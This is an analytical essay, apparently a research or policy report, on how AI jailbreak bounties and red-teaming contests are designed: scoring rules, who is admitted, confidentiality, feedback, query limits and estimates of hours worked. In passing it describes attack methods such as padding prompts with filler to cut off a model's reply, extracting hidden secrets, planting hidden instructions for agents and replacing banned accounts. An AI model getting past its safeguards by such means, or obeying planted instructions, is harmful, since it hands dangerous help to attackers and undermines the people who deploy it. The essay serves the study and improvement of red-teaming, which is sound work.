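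Participants sent about 49 percent of their practice prompts to ChatGPT, 41 percent to FlanT5-XXL and only 10 percent to GPT-3. The organizers had expected GPT-3 to be the most popular target because it was well known, had fewer defenses than ChatGPT and was the default in the practice interface. Schulhoff and colleagues attribute the difference to the ChatGPT bonus and the separate prize, although some participants also found FlanT5-XXL easier to fool in the early challenges.

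The bonus also led to an attack that the length penalty should have discouraged. ChatGPT often printed the required phrase and then kept writing, which counted as a failure. One team added thousands of tokens of filler to its prompt so that the model had room for only a few tokens of reply. Even with the penalty, a 4,000-token prompt that worked on ChatGPT scored 12,000 times the difficulty rating, compared with 9,900 times for a 100-token prompt that worked on another model. Scores at the top of the leaderboard rose sharply after teams began using this method. Average prompt length fell again as the deadline approached, probably because teams were trimming attacks that already worked.

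HackAPrompt's hardest challenge accepted only emojis, and nobody solved it. It attracted fewer prompts than some of the easier challenges, perhaps because participants could not see whether they were making progress. A bounty that pays nothing until every question is answered may also attract fewer attempts at its hardest questions.

In the agent contest, Nasr and colleagues gave each successful entry 5,000 points minus the number of tokens it used. Cutting a prompt from 200 tokens to 100 raised its score by only about 2 percent, from 4,800 to 4,900, so points alone gave little reason to shorten it. But whoever wrote the shortest successful prompt on each challenge also won $200, which a rival could take with a prompt just one token shorter. The organizers wanted participants to keep inventing new approaches, but someone with a working attack could compete for the prize by deleting words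 from it.

The contest's success rates can depend heavily on who attempts a task and how often they submit, which limits what a reader can learn from them. For each of five defenses, Nasr and colleagues ran the same task with and without the defense on six models. In 17 of the 30 comparisons, a larger share of attempts succeeded with the defense than without it. Against one model, the success rate was 9.3 percent without a filter called PromptGuard and 23.8 percent with it. The filter may have had an unexpected effect, but more likely the two groups of attempts differed. A participant who breaks a task and then submits 20 slightly shorter versions can raise the task's success rate a great deal, and so can one who arrives with an attack that worked elsewhere. Nasr and colleagues warn that inexperienced people and repeated submissions can dominate the averages.

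The extraction contest at SaTML, a conference on machine-learning security, charged for attempts instead of length. A team that found a secret scored

(1,050 − 50 × number of chats + any early bonus) × 0.85^(number of successful teams)

Teams could first practice without penalty on copies of each defense that held different secrets. The formula gave more points for breaking defenses that few other teams could break. For example, a team that took 15 scored chats to break a defense no other team broke would earn 425 points with the early bonus. A team that broke an easy defense in one chat would earn 167 points without a bonus if ten other teams also broke it.

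Teams were charged for each chat but not for each message, so longer conversations carried no extra charge. About 15 percent of the successful chats contained at least four messages from the attacker, compared with 6 percent of the unsuccessful ones. Long conversations may work better, as Debenedetti and colleagues argue, but HackAPrompt could not have shown this because it penalized length and judged each prompt separately.

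A team's total covered all but two of the 44 defenses, so the scoring also rewarded teams for breaking as many as possible. Two of the three winning teams developed a general attack and adapted it when it failed against a defense. Across the contest, participants held 137,063 chats but used only 40,878 different opening messages, and many of those began with the same words. The number of chats is therefore a poor guide to how many different ideas people tried.

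Defenders also responded to the rules. An attacking team had ten guesses at each secret and scored nothing if all ten were wrong. All three winning defenses included fake secrets, which could use up those guesses. Decoys would also confuse a real thief, but would matter less if the thief could test every candidate password.

### Many attacks or one complete break

These contests were a good way to show that defenses could fail. Attackers broke all 44 defenses in the extraction contest at least once. In the agent contest, at least one person succeeded in each of the 29 scenarios that Nasr and colleagues also attacked automatically. The scoring rule doesn't change whether an attack works, so the organizers could safely conclude that none of these defenses was reliable against determined people.

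The group result is not evidence that any one person had a complete solution. Only three participants attempted all 29 agent scenarios, and the best of them succeeded in 75 percent. Other participants broke the remaining scenarios. The best individual's result is more relevant to a developer worried about a novice with one jailbreak, but the group result matters more if attackers share their methods.

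A contest for many attacks also produces a collection that others can reuse, unlike a single-winner bounty. Schulhoff and colleagues used HackAPrompt's entries and earlier research to catalog 29 techniques, and developers can use such collections to train classifiers or test old attacks on new models. But the success rates in a collection depend on which attempts the organizers include. In HackAPrompt, 7.7 percent of practice prompts worked, compared with 83.2 percent of the prompts that people chose to submit for a score, and neither figure is the chance that an attacker would succeed on a given try.

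A bounty for one complete break tests something narrower, whether any participant could find a single method that got through the whole list. It can support a claim about universal jailbreaks that a leaderboard of short, separate attacks cannot. But it produces few examples, and once somebody wins a prize meant only for the first finder, others have little reason to report more methods, so the contest may not show how many exist.

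Gray Swan's public contests belong mainly to the first group. Its chief executive told Kahn that when the company opened its Arena in September 2024, contestants often broke Chinese models within minutes, while models from companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic took many hours but were usually broken within about a day. These times roughly rank models by how soon somebody got past their safeguards, but they cannot show how many kinds of harmful help the attacker could then get.

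For the $300,000 contest in October 2026, Gray Swan planned to release new attack scenarios every week until November 2. This gives latecomers new targets and makes it harder for one early discovery to decide the contest. The company also added beginner challenges, training certificates and a route to paid testing for the best performers, which give people a reason to enter even if they have little chance of a cash prize. These features should help Gray Swan collect attacks from more people. A developer who wanted to know whether one method could defeat every scenario would still need to reward that separately.

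Separate rewards can be small. HackAPrompt's $2,000 prize for attacks on FlanT5-XXL was about 5 percent of its $37,500 in total prizes, yet that model received 41 percent of the practice prompts. Some people may have chosen it because it was easy, but the result suggests that a small, clearly defined prize can draw people to a target they would neglect if they were competing only on the main leaderboard. A developer could keep most of the money for a complete jailbreak and offer a few smaller awards for attacks that work in an unfamiliar way, even if they get the model to answer only one or two questions.

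## Choosing who may take part and on what terms

Most jailbreak bounties require an application and a non-disclosure agreement, because participants see sensitive questions and may work on an unreleased system. These terms reduce the risk of misuse, but they also turn away some of the people most able to break the safeguard.

### Screening applicants for the 2024 bounty

In August 2024, Anthropic invited applications from experienced AI security researchers and people who had shown they could find jailbreaks. HackerOne's *Anthropic Expands Their Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* reprints the call. Applicants had until August 16, and Anthropic promised to contact the successful ones in the fall.

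Sharma and colleagues report that applicants described their experience with jailbreaking and answered open-ended questions. Claude 3 Opus, an Anthropic model, scored the answers from 1 to 5 for effort, skill and ethics, and Anthropic admitted the highest scorers. The company invited 405 people, six of whom came by other routes, so about half of the 800 applicants got in. Only 183 of those invited became active. Some of the rest may have lost interest while they waited for an answer, and others may have looked at the task and decided it was not worth their time.

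Losing people at each stage matters a great deal when few have the necessary skill. Suppose three of the 800 applicants could have found a universal jailbreak. If invitations and activity were unrelated to skill, each of the three had a 23 percent chance of being among the 183 active participants, and there was a 46 percent chance that none were. Even if perfect screening had invited all three, there would have been a 16 percent chance that none became active, because more than half of invitees did little or nothing. Skilled people are probably more likely to persist, so the real risk of losing all three may have been lower. Still, a developer might gain as much by following up with inactive invitees as by improving its application form.

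Applicants also chose one of three labels for their experience: new and looking to get started, part-time or hobbyist, or full-time bug-bounty hunter. Most of the people Anthropic invited had attacked language models before, and a "non-trivial proportion" were full-time hunters. These labels are self-reported and cover everyone Anthropic invited, so they don't show whether the experienced people did most of the work or were too busy to start.

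Written answers favor people who write well and have a record they can describe. A talented newcomer may have little to put on the form, and someone who learned by breaking other companies' rules may not want to admit it. Using a language model to score the answers is also a problem, because applicants could have had an AI system write them, and people skilled at manipulating language models could have tried to manipulate the scores that decided whether they got in. A person could have read all 800 forms in about 67 hours at five minutes each, which is little work for a program that later relied on thousands of hours of testing.

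The ethics score is easier to defend. Anthropic was about to give hundreds of people early access to a system and pay them to extract information about weapons, so it had good reason to avoid anyone who might sell what they found. But a real attacker would presumably score badly on an ethics test if they answered honestly. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that their participants were only a subset of potential adversaries. How much this matters depends on whether unscrupulous people know different methods. Many jailbreaking techniques circulate publicly, so a scrupulous red-teamer can learn most of what a criminal could. The screen is a bigger problem if it also removes people who publish jailbreaks for fun, since some of them are very skilled.

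### People who know the subject

Anthropic wanted to know whether its classifiers would block information about weapons, but it did not ask specifically for chemists or biologists. In May 2025, it again asked for experienced red-teamers and people skilled at finding jailbreaks. It also carried over the participants from 2024, which kept trained people in the program but made them more likely to repeat their earlier approaches. OpenAI's call for its GPT-5 bounty was broader and invited people with experience of chemical and biological risk as well as red-teamers and security researchers.

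A biologist with no record of jailbreaking may therefore assume that Anthropic's program is not for them, or may apply and get a low score for skill. That is a loss, because an expert can think of harmless-sounding questions whose answers would still help an attacker, and can tell when a long technical reply is worthless. Many of the high-scoring answers in 2024 were of little use, and participants with scientific training would have been better able to see that.

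The argument against recruiting such experts is that Anthropic worries most about novices. An expert can supply missing knowledge in the prompt, as one participant in the February 2025 contest did, so a novice may not be able to repeat an expert's successful attack. To avoid this problem, a developer could pair an experienced jailbreaker with a scientist who judges the answers but does not write the prompts. The scientist's knowledge would then improve the assessment without making the attack unrealistically strong.

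### Comparing the entry terms

Different terms discourage different people, as the table shows.

| Program | What entrants must accept | Who is likely to stay away |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's biology bounty | Application with name, affiliation and experience; existing ChatGPT account; non-disclosure agreement | Researchers who want to publish; anonymous jailbreakers; people whose accounts OpenAI has closed |
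| Anthropic's bounty on HackerOne | Application; HackerOne and Claude Console accounts; non-disclosure agreement | Researchers who want to publish; scientists with no jailbreaking record |
| Public contests | Little vetting, but organizers often publish the attacks | Specialists with better-paid work; people who want to keep a method for later use |

OpenAI describes its application as short and accepts new ones continuously. People who applied to the GPT-5.5 program did not have to apply again when it became permanent. Still, someone known only by a pseudonym may not want to give a real name and sign a contract. The request for an affiliation may also discourage independent researchers, even if OpenAI would have accepted them, because many skilled jailbreakers are hobbyists with no institution to name.

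Pay also affects who takes part. A person with a reputation for breaking models may prefer the steadier pay of contract work, or may take a jailbreak to another buyer. One such buyer is 0DIN, a rival bounty program that published *One jailbreak made headlines we already had 11* (2026). 0DIN counted 11 jailbreaks that worked on Claude Fable 5, an Anthropic model released in June 2026, before Anthropic suspended access. It had counted 91 for Opus 4.8 and 130 for Opus 4.7. These totals do not establish how harmful the jailbreaks were, and 0DIN uses the same post to promote its scanning tool. But they suggest that Anthropic's own bounty receives only some of the jailbreaks people find.

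Anthropic can also learn about methods devised by people who will not join. Since May 2025, it has accepted reports of universal jailbreaks from anyone who finds them on social media or a public forum. This works only after the inventor has posted the method, when others can use it too.

### What participants may publish

The current rules in Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026) let participants disclose that the program exists and that they are in it. They need Anthropic's permission to disclose almost anything else, including the test questions, details of the classifiers, the identities of other participants and jailbreaks that Anthropic has already fixed. Anthropic may use, share and publish the data participants submit indefinitely, without owing them anything further.

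A doctoral student who finds a new universal jailbreak could publish a paper on it or earn up to $35,000, but confidentiality rules may prevent them from doing both. Students and academics who depend on publications therefore have a strong reason to work outside the program, where they can use the same skills on an ordinary account or a downloadable model. Professors did join the 2024 bounty, so confidentiality does not deter every academic.

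There is a good case for secrecy even after a fix. Blocking one prompt may leave close variants working, and a published description would help people find them. The target questions also become less useful once public, because a developer can no longer tell whether a participant has found a general method or copied answers that work only for that list.

However, permanent secrecy prevents people outside the company from checking whether the developer described a break fairly. It may also leave other developers exposed, since a jailbreak for one model often works on others. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) proposes a shared system for sending reports of such flaws to every developer they affect. Under Anthropic's rules, a participant whose method also worked on ChatGPT would need permission before warning OpenAI.

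A developer could let participants publish a general account of their method and its score after a fixed delay, while keeping the prompts and answers confidential. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers++* describes, with mild examples, two classes of attack that got past the company's earlier classifiers, so Anthropic evidently considers some general descriptions safe to release. Letting participants publish similar descriptions would make the program more attractive to academics at little extra risk.

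Confidentiality can affect how serious a jailbreak appears. Anthropic has proposed a draft scale for rating jailbreaks that unlock help with cyberattacks, and one of its four components is how easily an attacker could obtain the technique. A public technique gets the full score on that component, while one that a trusted reporter keeps confidential gets zero. This is a sensible way to estimate immediate danger, but if two people found equally serious weaknesses in the same safeguard, the one who signed a non-disclosure agreement would produce the lower rating.

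### Accounts and the cost of access

Participants in Anthropic's program must create a separate Claude Console account using an email alias from HackerOne. The extra step probably discourages a few people, but it lets Anthropic distinguish authorized attacks from real ones. It should also reduce the risk that participants lose their personal accounts. That risk worries people who use the same model for their job, because a small bounty might not make up for the loss.

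OpenAI requires participants to have an existing ChatGPT account, which presumably excludes people it has banned. Some of them will have been banned for successful jailbreaking. OpenAI may have good reason not to trust them, but it learns nothing from them through the bounty.

Access can also be expensive. Anthropic originally gave its bounty participants credits to spend on its API, the paid service through which software sends requests to a model. Claude Opus 4 cost $15 per million input tokens at its release in 2025, so a 100,000-token prompt cost $1.50, and a thousand attempts cost $1,500 before counting the model's replies. A participant with limited credits would have reason to avoid very long prompts and automated searches, even though a well-funded attacker might use both.

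For its two newest systems in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Anthropic replaced the credits with a model alias, a name that gave participants free access to the guarded model. According to the paper, this made participation easier and prevented misuse of the platform. Credits were presumably open to misuse because people could spend them on unrelated work, whereas the alias gave access only to the system under test. Someone could still use the free model for ordinary tasks, so Anthropic requires participants to use the alias only for authorized red-teaming.

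The alias now matches Anthropic's most advanced public model and its classifiers. This makes the results more relevant to the public, because participants attack the same protections a criminal would face.

### Legal protection for outside testers

A bounty permits only the attacks it covers, and only by the people it admits. About half of the 2024 applicants told Anthropic about their jailbreaking experience and then were not permitted to continue. A potential applicant who already feared losing an account might reasonably have decided not to identify themselves.

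Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues argued in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024) that AI companies' terms of service, which prohibit many of the things a safety tester has to do, discourage good-faith research because testers fear that a company will suspend their accounts or sue them. They considered company-run access programs a poor substitute because the company chooses the researchers and may prefer those who are unlikely to embarrass it.

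Researchers have proposed two protections for people who test AI systems in good faith. Under a legal safe harbor, a company would promise not to take legal action against good-faith researchers who followed its rules for reporting flaws. Under a technical safe harbor, it would also protect them from account suspension. The company could let an independent body, such as a university, vet researchers, or it could keep control of its accounts but give suspended researchers a fair way to appeal.

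The second protection probably matters more for jailbreaking. Lawsuits are expensive and attract publicity, while a company can close an account in seconds, perhaps without anyone reading the conversations. An automated system that scans for requests about weapons cannot easily distinguish a volunteer tester from a criminal, because both send the same text.

The legal risk is still hard to assess. The main American law against hacking, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, prohibits accessing a computer without authorization. In 2022, the Justice Department told federal prosecutors not to bring charges under it for good-faith security research, which it defined as work to test, investigate or correct a security flaw. It is unclear whether a way to extract a dangerous recipe from a chatbot counts as a security flaw, and the policy does not prevent a company from suing.

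One objection to protecting researchers is that criminals would call themselves researchers. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues reply that the protection would depend on good faith and responsible reporting, so companies could still act against people who did harm. That is a fair answer for lawsuits, where there is time to examine the facts, but it is less convincing for account suspensions, because a company that waits to learn someone's intentions may give them time to extract dangerous information. For the most dangerous subjects, vetting researchers in advance seems hard to avoid, though an independent body could do it. For bias, false information and other less dangerous problems, promising to restore accounts after a successful appeal would remove much of researchers' fear of suspension at little risk.

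### Opening the doors at DEF CON

Public events avoid many of these barriers. At the DEF CON hacking conference in August 2023, a year before the contest that McGregor and colleagues describe, organizers provided laptops on which 2,244 people attacked language models from eight companies. Participants did not need their own accounts or a record of red-teaming. They chose from 21 challenges, such as getting a model to reveal a hidden credit card number or state a false fact, and held more than 17,000 conversations.

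Each DEF CON session lasted 50 minutes. If everyone had used one full session, the total would have been 1,870 hours, though some people queued for more turns and others presumably left early. Anthropic's 2024 bounty had about a twelfth as many active participants, but on its central estimate they spent two and a half times as many hours in total, an average of almost 26 each. The four universal attacks on the oldest system in Anthropic's later campaigns took an average of 27 hours, by their finders' own estimates. Even an excellent red-teamer would have had little chance of developing such an attack in one DEF CON session.

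The event was better suited to finding problems that ordinary users might encounter. People from different backgrounds ask different questions, and a false or biased answer can do harm even when the prompt took little effort to write. The organizers also brought in students and community groups who would rarely have applied to an expert program. But most participants were people who could get to Las Vegas in August, and few had reason to use their best methods in a short public session.

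Anthropic's online contest in February 2025 shows that open entry can produce serious attacks when participants have more time. It drew far fewer people than DEF CON, but they had a week, and one of them found a universal jailbreak.

### A method kept outside the bounties

In July 2026, the anonymous jailbreaker known as Pliny the Liberator said that he had a universal method and was withholding it outside any bounty. The claim is unverified, but his history makes it more credible than it would be from a stranger. Infobae's *Prometía mayor seguridad* (2026) reports that he has found weaknesses in ChatGPT, Grok and earlier versions of Claude, and has worked with OpenAI to strengthen its protections. Citing *Time*, it says he began publishing his techniques after several companies ignored his private warnings. In June, he claimed to have broken through Claude Fable 5's safeguards less than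 48 hours after its release.

Events that month may have given him a reason to keep the next method quiet. According to the AI Safety Newsletter's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release*, the US government restricted Fable 5 because of a cybersecurity jailbreak and lifted the restrictions on June 30. 0DIN named Pliny's viral jailbreak as the immediate cause of the restrictions. Whether or not 0DIN is right, a jailbreaker who wants the public to keep access to powerful models could now worry that publishing a method would get a model withdrawn.

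He might also earn more by waiting, because a developer that buys his method will try to block it. If he expected the method to work on three more major models, and each public demonstration brought him more than about $17,000 in paid work or other support, keeping it would be worth more than OpenAI's $50,000 prize. That is possible for someone whose reputation depends on breaking new models quickly.

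If the claim is true, a null result from a bounty during that period would mean only that no entrant had found and reported a universal jailbreak, while at least one person outside the bounty had found one. *Constitutional Classifiers++* describes a confirmed case in which outside experts broke a system that had survived its bounty. The claim would also mean that the prizes and terms had failed to attract someone developers badly needed to hear from, though it would still be unclear whether the money, the secrecy or the need to give his name had put him off.

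There is good reason to doubt such claims, since anyone can claim to have a secret method and doing so attracts attention. "Universal" could also mean that the method works on many models, or on many mildly forbidden requests, but doesn't get detailed answers to a full list of questions about weapons. Such a method might fail OpenAI's test or Anthropic's rubric.

Pliny would find it difficult to prove the claim without revealing his method. An independent tester such as Britain's AI Security Institute could give him questions he had never seen and grade the answers without looking at his prompts. But if he ran the attack on the developer's servers, the developer could find the prompts in its logs. If he has already tried the method on a company's public model, that company may unknowingly have a copy of it in its logs.

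## Limiting submissions, feedback and time

A red-teaming program can restrict queries, submissions and feedback, which are easy to confuse. A query limit caps the number of messages a participant may send to the model. A submission limit caps the number of finished attacks they may hand in for grading. A feedback rule determines how much the organizer tells them about why an attack failed. For example, a participant might send 500 queries, submit the two most promising results, and learn only that both failed.

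Limiting queries restricts how much participants can search for a jailbreak. They can still search extensively if only submissions to the grader are limited, so a program with unlimited queries and two submissions can be a long and thorough test.

These limits vary widely. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 228 red-teaming exercises and automated methods. Time limits generally ran from 30 minutes to two weeks. Some organizers set a fixed number of queries, and others continued until the results met a stopping criterion. The paper's experiment on how instructions affect attacks kept resource limits constant, so it provides no evidence about their effects.

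### How Anthropic's feedback changed

Anthropic has used three different arrangements.

| Program | Chances to have an attack graded | What participants learned |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 bounty | One submission and, for most of the program, one retry | Which answers passed, but not their scores |
| February 2025 contest | Automatic grader that participants could rerun | Whether each answer passed |
| Later campaigns against the two newest systems | No limit published | Practice questions and their rubrics, in advance |

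Sharma and colleagues applied the 2024 limit to each report rather than to each person, and some participants filed several reports. Someone who had used the retry on one attack could therefore get more feedback by reporting another. The feedback was coarse, because an answer that missed the threshold by one point got the same verdict as an answer that scored zero.

In the February 2025 contest, participants did not have to wait for a reviewer. Anthropic counted more than 300,000 chat interactions, or about 885 per participant and 80 per hour of estimated work. At that pace, a participant could change a prompt, check the result and change it again within minutes. Reruns also made borderline answers more likely to pass at least once. For example, an answer that a grader passes one time in ten would have a 52 percent chance of passing at least once in seven runs.

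Supplying rubrics lets participants get feedback before their first submission. They can grade their own attempts at the practice questions as often as they like, so a submission limit matters less. According to *Constitutional Classifiers++*, the practice material improved submissions, made red-teaming more efficient and made reports easier to evaluate. But Anthropic introduced the material along with several other changes and published no comparison with a group that did not receive it.

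The experiment by Feffer and colleagues provides some indirect evidence. They gave an AI attacker 45 versions of red-teaming instructions and ran 22,500 attacks on five models. More attacks succeeded when the instructions included examples, but fewer did when the instructions explicitly defined the harm. A practice question with its rubric is partly an example and partly a definition, so these results do not settle whether it should help. People may also respond to instructions differently from an AI attacker.

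### How retries add up

The value of a retry depends on what the participant learns from the failure. Suppose a jailbreak has an 80 percent chance of getting each of ten questions answered, independently on each try. A participant who learns only that the submission failed has to start again with all ten questions, but one who learns which answers passed can keep those and retry only the rest.

After k rounds without that information, the chance of having passed all ten questions in the same round is 1 − (1 − 0.8^10)^k. With it, each question has a 1 − 0.2^k chance of having passed at least once, so the chance of passing all ten is (1 − 0.2^k)^10.

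| Rounds of grading | Told only that the submission failed | Told which answers passed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11% | 11% |
| 2 | 20% | 66% |
| 3 | 29% | 92% |

With this feedback, one retry makes success six times as likely. The gain is smaller in absolute terms when one question is much harder than the rest. If nine questions each have an 88 percent chance and the tenth has an 8 percent chance, one retry raises the chance of passing all ten from 2.5 percent to about 13 percent.

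The calculation also assumes that participants can keep their old answers. OpenAI requires one prompt to work on every question, so a participant who edits the prompt to fix one answer may lose another. The same feedback therefore helps less under this rule than in a program that lets people adapt a method to each question.

Real attempts also show the effect of persistence. In the paper *IH-Challenge* (2026), OpenAI trained a small model, GPT-5-Mini, to follow a developer's instructions when a user's instructions conflict with them. OpenAI then asked 127 remote workers to attack the original model, the retrained model, and the retrained model with a monitor that checked its replies. The workers could refine their attacks after each failure.

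| System | Average attempts per task | Success per attempt | Success per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 33 | 1.5% | 36.2% |
| Retrained model | 52 | 0.4% | 11.7% |
| Retrained model with monitor | 43 | 0.2% | 7.1% |

A program that allowed one attempt per task might have reported that even the original model resisted more than 98 percent of attacks. But extra attempts helped less than they would if each had the same independent chance of success. If each attempt had a 0.4 percent chance, at least one of 52 independent attempts would succeed about 19 percent of the time, but OpenAI observed 11.7 percent. Successes probably clustered, with some people finding a method that worked repeatedly on a task and others finding none.

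A query limit could also distort the comparison between the models. The workers made about 60 percent more attempts per task against the retrained model than against the original, so a limit of 33 would probably have cut off more of the attacks on the retrained model and exaggerated the benefit of the training. *ContextualJailbreak* (2026) reports that a limit on attempts in automated attacks protected stronger models much more than weak ones. No developer appears to have published a comparison of human attacks on the same safeguard with and without a limit on queries or submissions.

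### Does feedback make the test harder than real misuse?

Sharma and colleagues call their feedback rule "conservative", meaning it should make the safeguard look weaker than it would be in real use. Participants learned which answers were detailed enough to pass, whereas a typical user would lack the expertise to judge. Anthropic makes the same argument about the February 2025 grader. A real attacker could test an answer only by trying to follow it, which is much harder and slower than submitting it to a grader. If each test took just one day, an attacker could check seven answers in the contest's seven days.

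This is a good argument about novices working alone, but it covers only part of what an attacker needs to know. An attacker, like a red-teamer, finds out immediately when a classifier blocks a reply or the model refuses, so he can learn to get past the safeguard without a grader. He still has no way to tell whether the answer he eventually gets is correct.

An attacker can also get help checking the answers. He might spot plain nonsense by consulting another AI model or a textbook, and an accomplice with scientific training could catch subtler mistakes. None of these is as good as a rubric built from the unguarded model's answers, but Anthropic's argument becomes weaker as the attacker gets better advice.

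Feedback can also misdirect participants. In 2024, the grader sometimes passed harmless answers. A participant who learned that a vague industrial guide had passed on three questions had a good reason to try the same approach on the other seven. Doing so would have raised their score without testing whether the safeguard could withhold dangerous help. In such cases, more feedback makes the test of the safeguard less demanding, when Anthropic intended it to make the test more demanding.

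The argument is different for attacks on AI agents, where attackers can often see for themselves whether an attack worked. *Render Before Reading* (2026) tests a defense that turns text into an image before an agent reads it. Seven expert red-teamers spent 144 hours trying to hijack agents with hidden instructions. After each attempt, they saw the agent's reply and the actions it had tried to take. They submitted 2,894 strategies, about one every three minutes, and 386 (13 percent) worked on at least one model with or without the defense.

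An attacker who plants instructions on a web page normally can't see what a stranger's agent does with them, but if anyone can buy the agent, he can test the instructions on his own copy. The feedback the experts received was therefore fairly realistic. Having a copy is less useful to someone seeking a model's help with a weapon, because he can see whether the model answered but not whether the answer was right.

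Submission counts are also hard to compare across programs because programs differ in what they count as a submission. The 2024 bounty received 113 reports, or one for every 42 hours of work, based on Anthropic's central estimate of the hours worked. Each report was a finished attack on ten questions, with only one retry allowed, whereas the experts submitted more often because they could send in each new idea as they thought of it.

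### What real attackers have that participants lack

Anthropic compares a red-teamer who has a grader with an attacker who has none. But the attacker is better off in other ways, because he has no deadline and no limit on how many finished attacks he can use.

Real attackers have no submission limit, but this is less of an advantage than it may seem, because a submission is mainly a request for grading, which they cannot make. A limit can still cause a program to miss a break, because a red-teamer with five promising versions of an attack and only two submissions may submit the wrong two. A real attacker could use all five, though a novice would struggle to tell which answers to trust.

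Attackers can also share what they know. Suppose a universal jailbreak needs three tricks, and each participant has a 10 percent chance of discovering each one. If a hundred people work alone, there is about a 10 percent chance that at least one of them will discover all three. If they pool their discoveries, they will almost certainly have all three.

Programs usually discourage participants from sharing jailbreaks. Anthropic forbids them to disclose jailbreaks outside its bounty program, and a prize for the first finder gives them a reason not to share with other participants. In the *IH-Challenge* test, OpenAI set a bounty for each combination of system and task. It contributed $30 per assigned worker, usually $510 in total, and split the money among those who succeeded. It chose this design partly to discourage sharing, which would have made individuals look more capable than they were.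 Discouraging sharing is sensible if the aim is to measure what one person can do, but the result then understates what cooperating attackers could do.

These differences push the result in opposite directions, and nobody has measured how large they are. Anthropic's claim to be conservative can therefore be relied on only for feedback, and its later campaigns are a reason not to extend the claim to the whole test. In those campaigns, participants had practice rubrics and free access but missed the universal jailbreaks that outside experts found for one system. The experts may simply have been more skilled, but generous feedback clearly did not make up for whatever advantages the experts had.

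### Seven days, two months or three

A program's length determines which attacks people have time to develop. According to HackerOne, Anthropic's contest ran from February 3 to 10, 2025. The 2024 bounty lasted two months. Cyber Security News (2026) reports that OpenAI scheduled testing of GPT-5.5 from April 28 to July 27, 2026, or 13 weeks.

One universal attack in Anthropic's later campaigns reportedly took 100 hours to develop. The table shows how many hours a week someone would have to work to develop a similar attack before each program closed.

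| Program | Time available | Hours per week for a 100-hour attack |
|---|---|---|
| February 2025 contest | 1 week | 100 |
| 2024 bounty | About 9 weeks | About 12 |
| GPT-5.5 bounty, from the start | 13 weeks | 8 |
| GPT-5.5 bounty, for someone who applied on the last day | At most 5 weeks | At least 20 |

Someone with a full-time job could spend eight or twelve hours a week on red-teaming, but not a hundred. A short contest therefore favors people who can take time off, work in teams or start with an attack they have already developed. All four winners of the February 2025 contest finished on the sixth or seventh day.

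Admitting people in stages has a similar effect. OpenAI accepted applications for the GPT-5.5 program until June 22, eight weeks after testing began, so the last applicants had less than 40 percent of the testing period left. OpenAI's *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025) set its application deadline for September 15, the day before testing began, so everyone admitted by then could start at the same time. But it gave no end date, so if OpenAI announced a null result, outsiders could not tell how long the safeguard had withstood testing.

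A longer program does not guarantee proportionally more work. Participants in the 2024 bounty averaged almost 26 hours over two months, compared with about 11 in the one-week contest. The bounty lasted almost nine times as long, but its participants worked only a little over twice as many hours on average. Most of the value of a long program probably comes from the few people who use the extra weeks for a difficult attack.

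### Suspending the usual defenses

A developer that detects an attack in ordinary use can close the attacker's account or change the safeguard. During a test, it has to decide whether to do either.

Anthropic generally let participants continue after the classifiers blocked them. It described the 2024 bounty as a test in a "controlled environment" before public deployment. It counted participants as active only if the classifiers had blocked them at least three times. A program could hardly work if it stopped participants after a block, because red-teamers learn from failed attempts what gets through.

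Anthropic points out that in ordinary use it could investigate users who repeatedly trigger its classifiers and then fix the weakness they are exploiting. It did neither during the February 2025 contest, so in this respect the contest was a harder test of the safeguard than real use would be.

The size of the advantage depends on how easily an attacker can replace a closed account. Suppose each attempt has a 0.4 percent chance of success, as in OpenAI's test of its retrained model, and the developer closes an account after ten failures. Each account then gives the attacker about a 4 percent chance of success, so he would need about 25 accounts on average. He may give up if each new account requires identity checks, but the closures will hardly slow him down if he can create accounts automatically.

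OpenAI's public Safety Bug Bounty pays for ways to evade suspensions and bans, while its private campaigns pay for jailbreaks. Neither program measures how often someone could develop a jailbreak while keeping enough accounts open to finish it. The biology bounty comes closer because it requires the winning prompt to avoid moderation. But its published rules don't specify whether participants can lose their accounts over earlier failed attempts, how many times they may submit, or how much OpenAI tells them about a failure.

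Anthropic lists testing its monitoring systems as one purpose of its ongoing bounty. The program can show whether the monitors recognize a new jailbreak. Because participants work through a model alias reserved for red-teaming, it may be less informative about whether the monitors would find one attacker among millions of ordinary users.

Changing the safeguard during a test also makes it unclear which version the results describe. Anthropic kept its classifiers fixed in February 2025, so a trick discovered on the first day still worked on the last, and all the results apply to one version. The results don't measure the developer's ability to respond, but fixing a weakness the next morning doesn't help if an attacker got all the answers he needed the evening before.

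Permanent programs test the product as it changes, as Anthropic's does through its free alias. NDTV's *OpenAI Doubles Bounty Reward To $50,000 In Safety Push* reports that OpenAI made its biology bounty permanent to find and fix weaknesses continuously. This is better for users than leaving a known weakness in place for months, but participants may have to start again whenever the target changes. Someone who spends ten hours a week on a 100-hour attack needs ten weeks, and an update in the eighth week could undo most of the work.

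OpenAI added GPT-5.6 to its bounty on July 9 and removed GPT-5.5 after July 27. A participant who hadn't finished an attack on GPT-5.5 by then would have had to adapt it to GPT-5.6 to earn the prize. If nobody claimed the prize by the end of August, that would reflect fewer than eight weeks of attacks on GPT-5.6, even though the bounty had been running since April.

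## Turning activity into hours and discovery rates

After a program closes, the developer has to turn query logs and graded reports into figures that outsiders can understand. Bug bounty participants don't record their hours, so a total such as "over 3,000 hours" is an estimate. Software does count queries, which makes a rate of breaks per thousand queries more exact in that respect, but the rate depends on whose queries the developer includes. The rates Anthropic published for its newer safeguards are also each based on a handful of successful attacks.

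### From query logs to hours

To estimate the hours in the 2024 bounty, Sharma and colleagues divided time into blocks of equal length, which they call buckets. If a participant sent at least one query during a bucket, they counted the whole bucket as work. For each person,

hours = number of buckets with a query × length of a bucket

Suppose someone sent queries at 10:02, 10:04, 10:20, 10:50 and 14:10. The estimate depends heavily on the length of the buckets.

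| Bucket length | Buckets with a query | Estimated work |
|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 4 | 20 minutes |
| 15 minutes | 4 | 1 hour |
| 30 minutes | 3 | 1 hour 30 minutes |
| 60 minutes | 2 | 2 hours |

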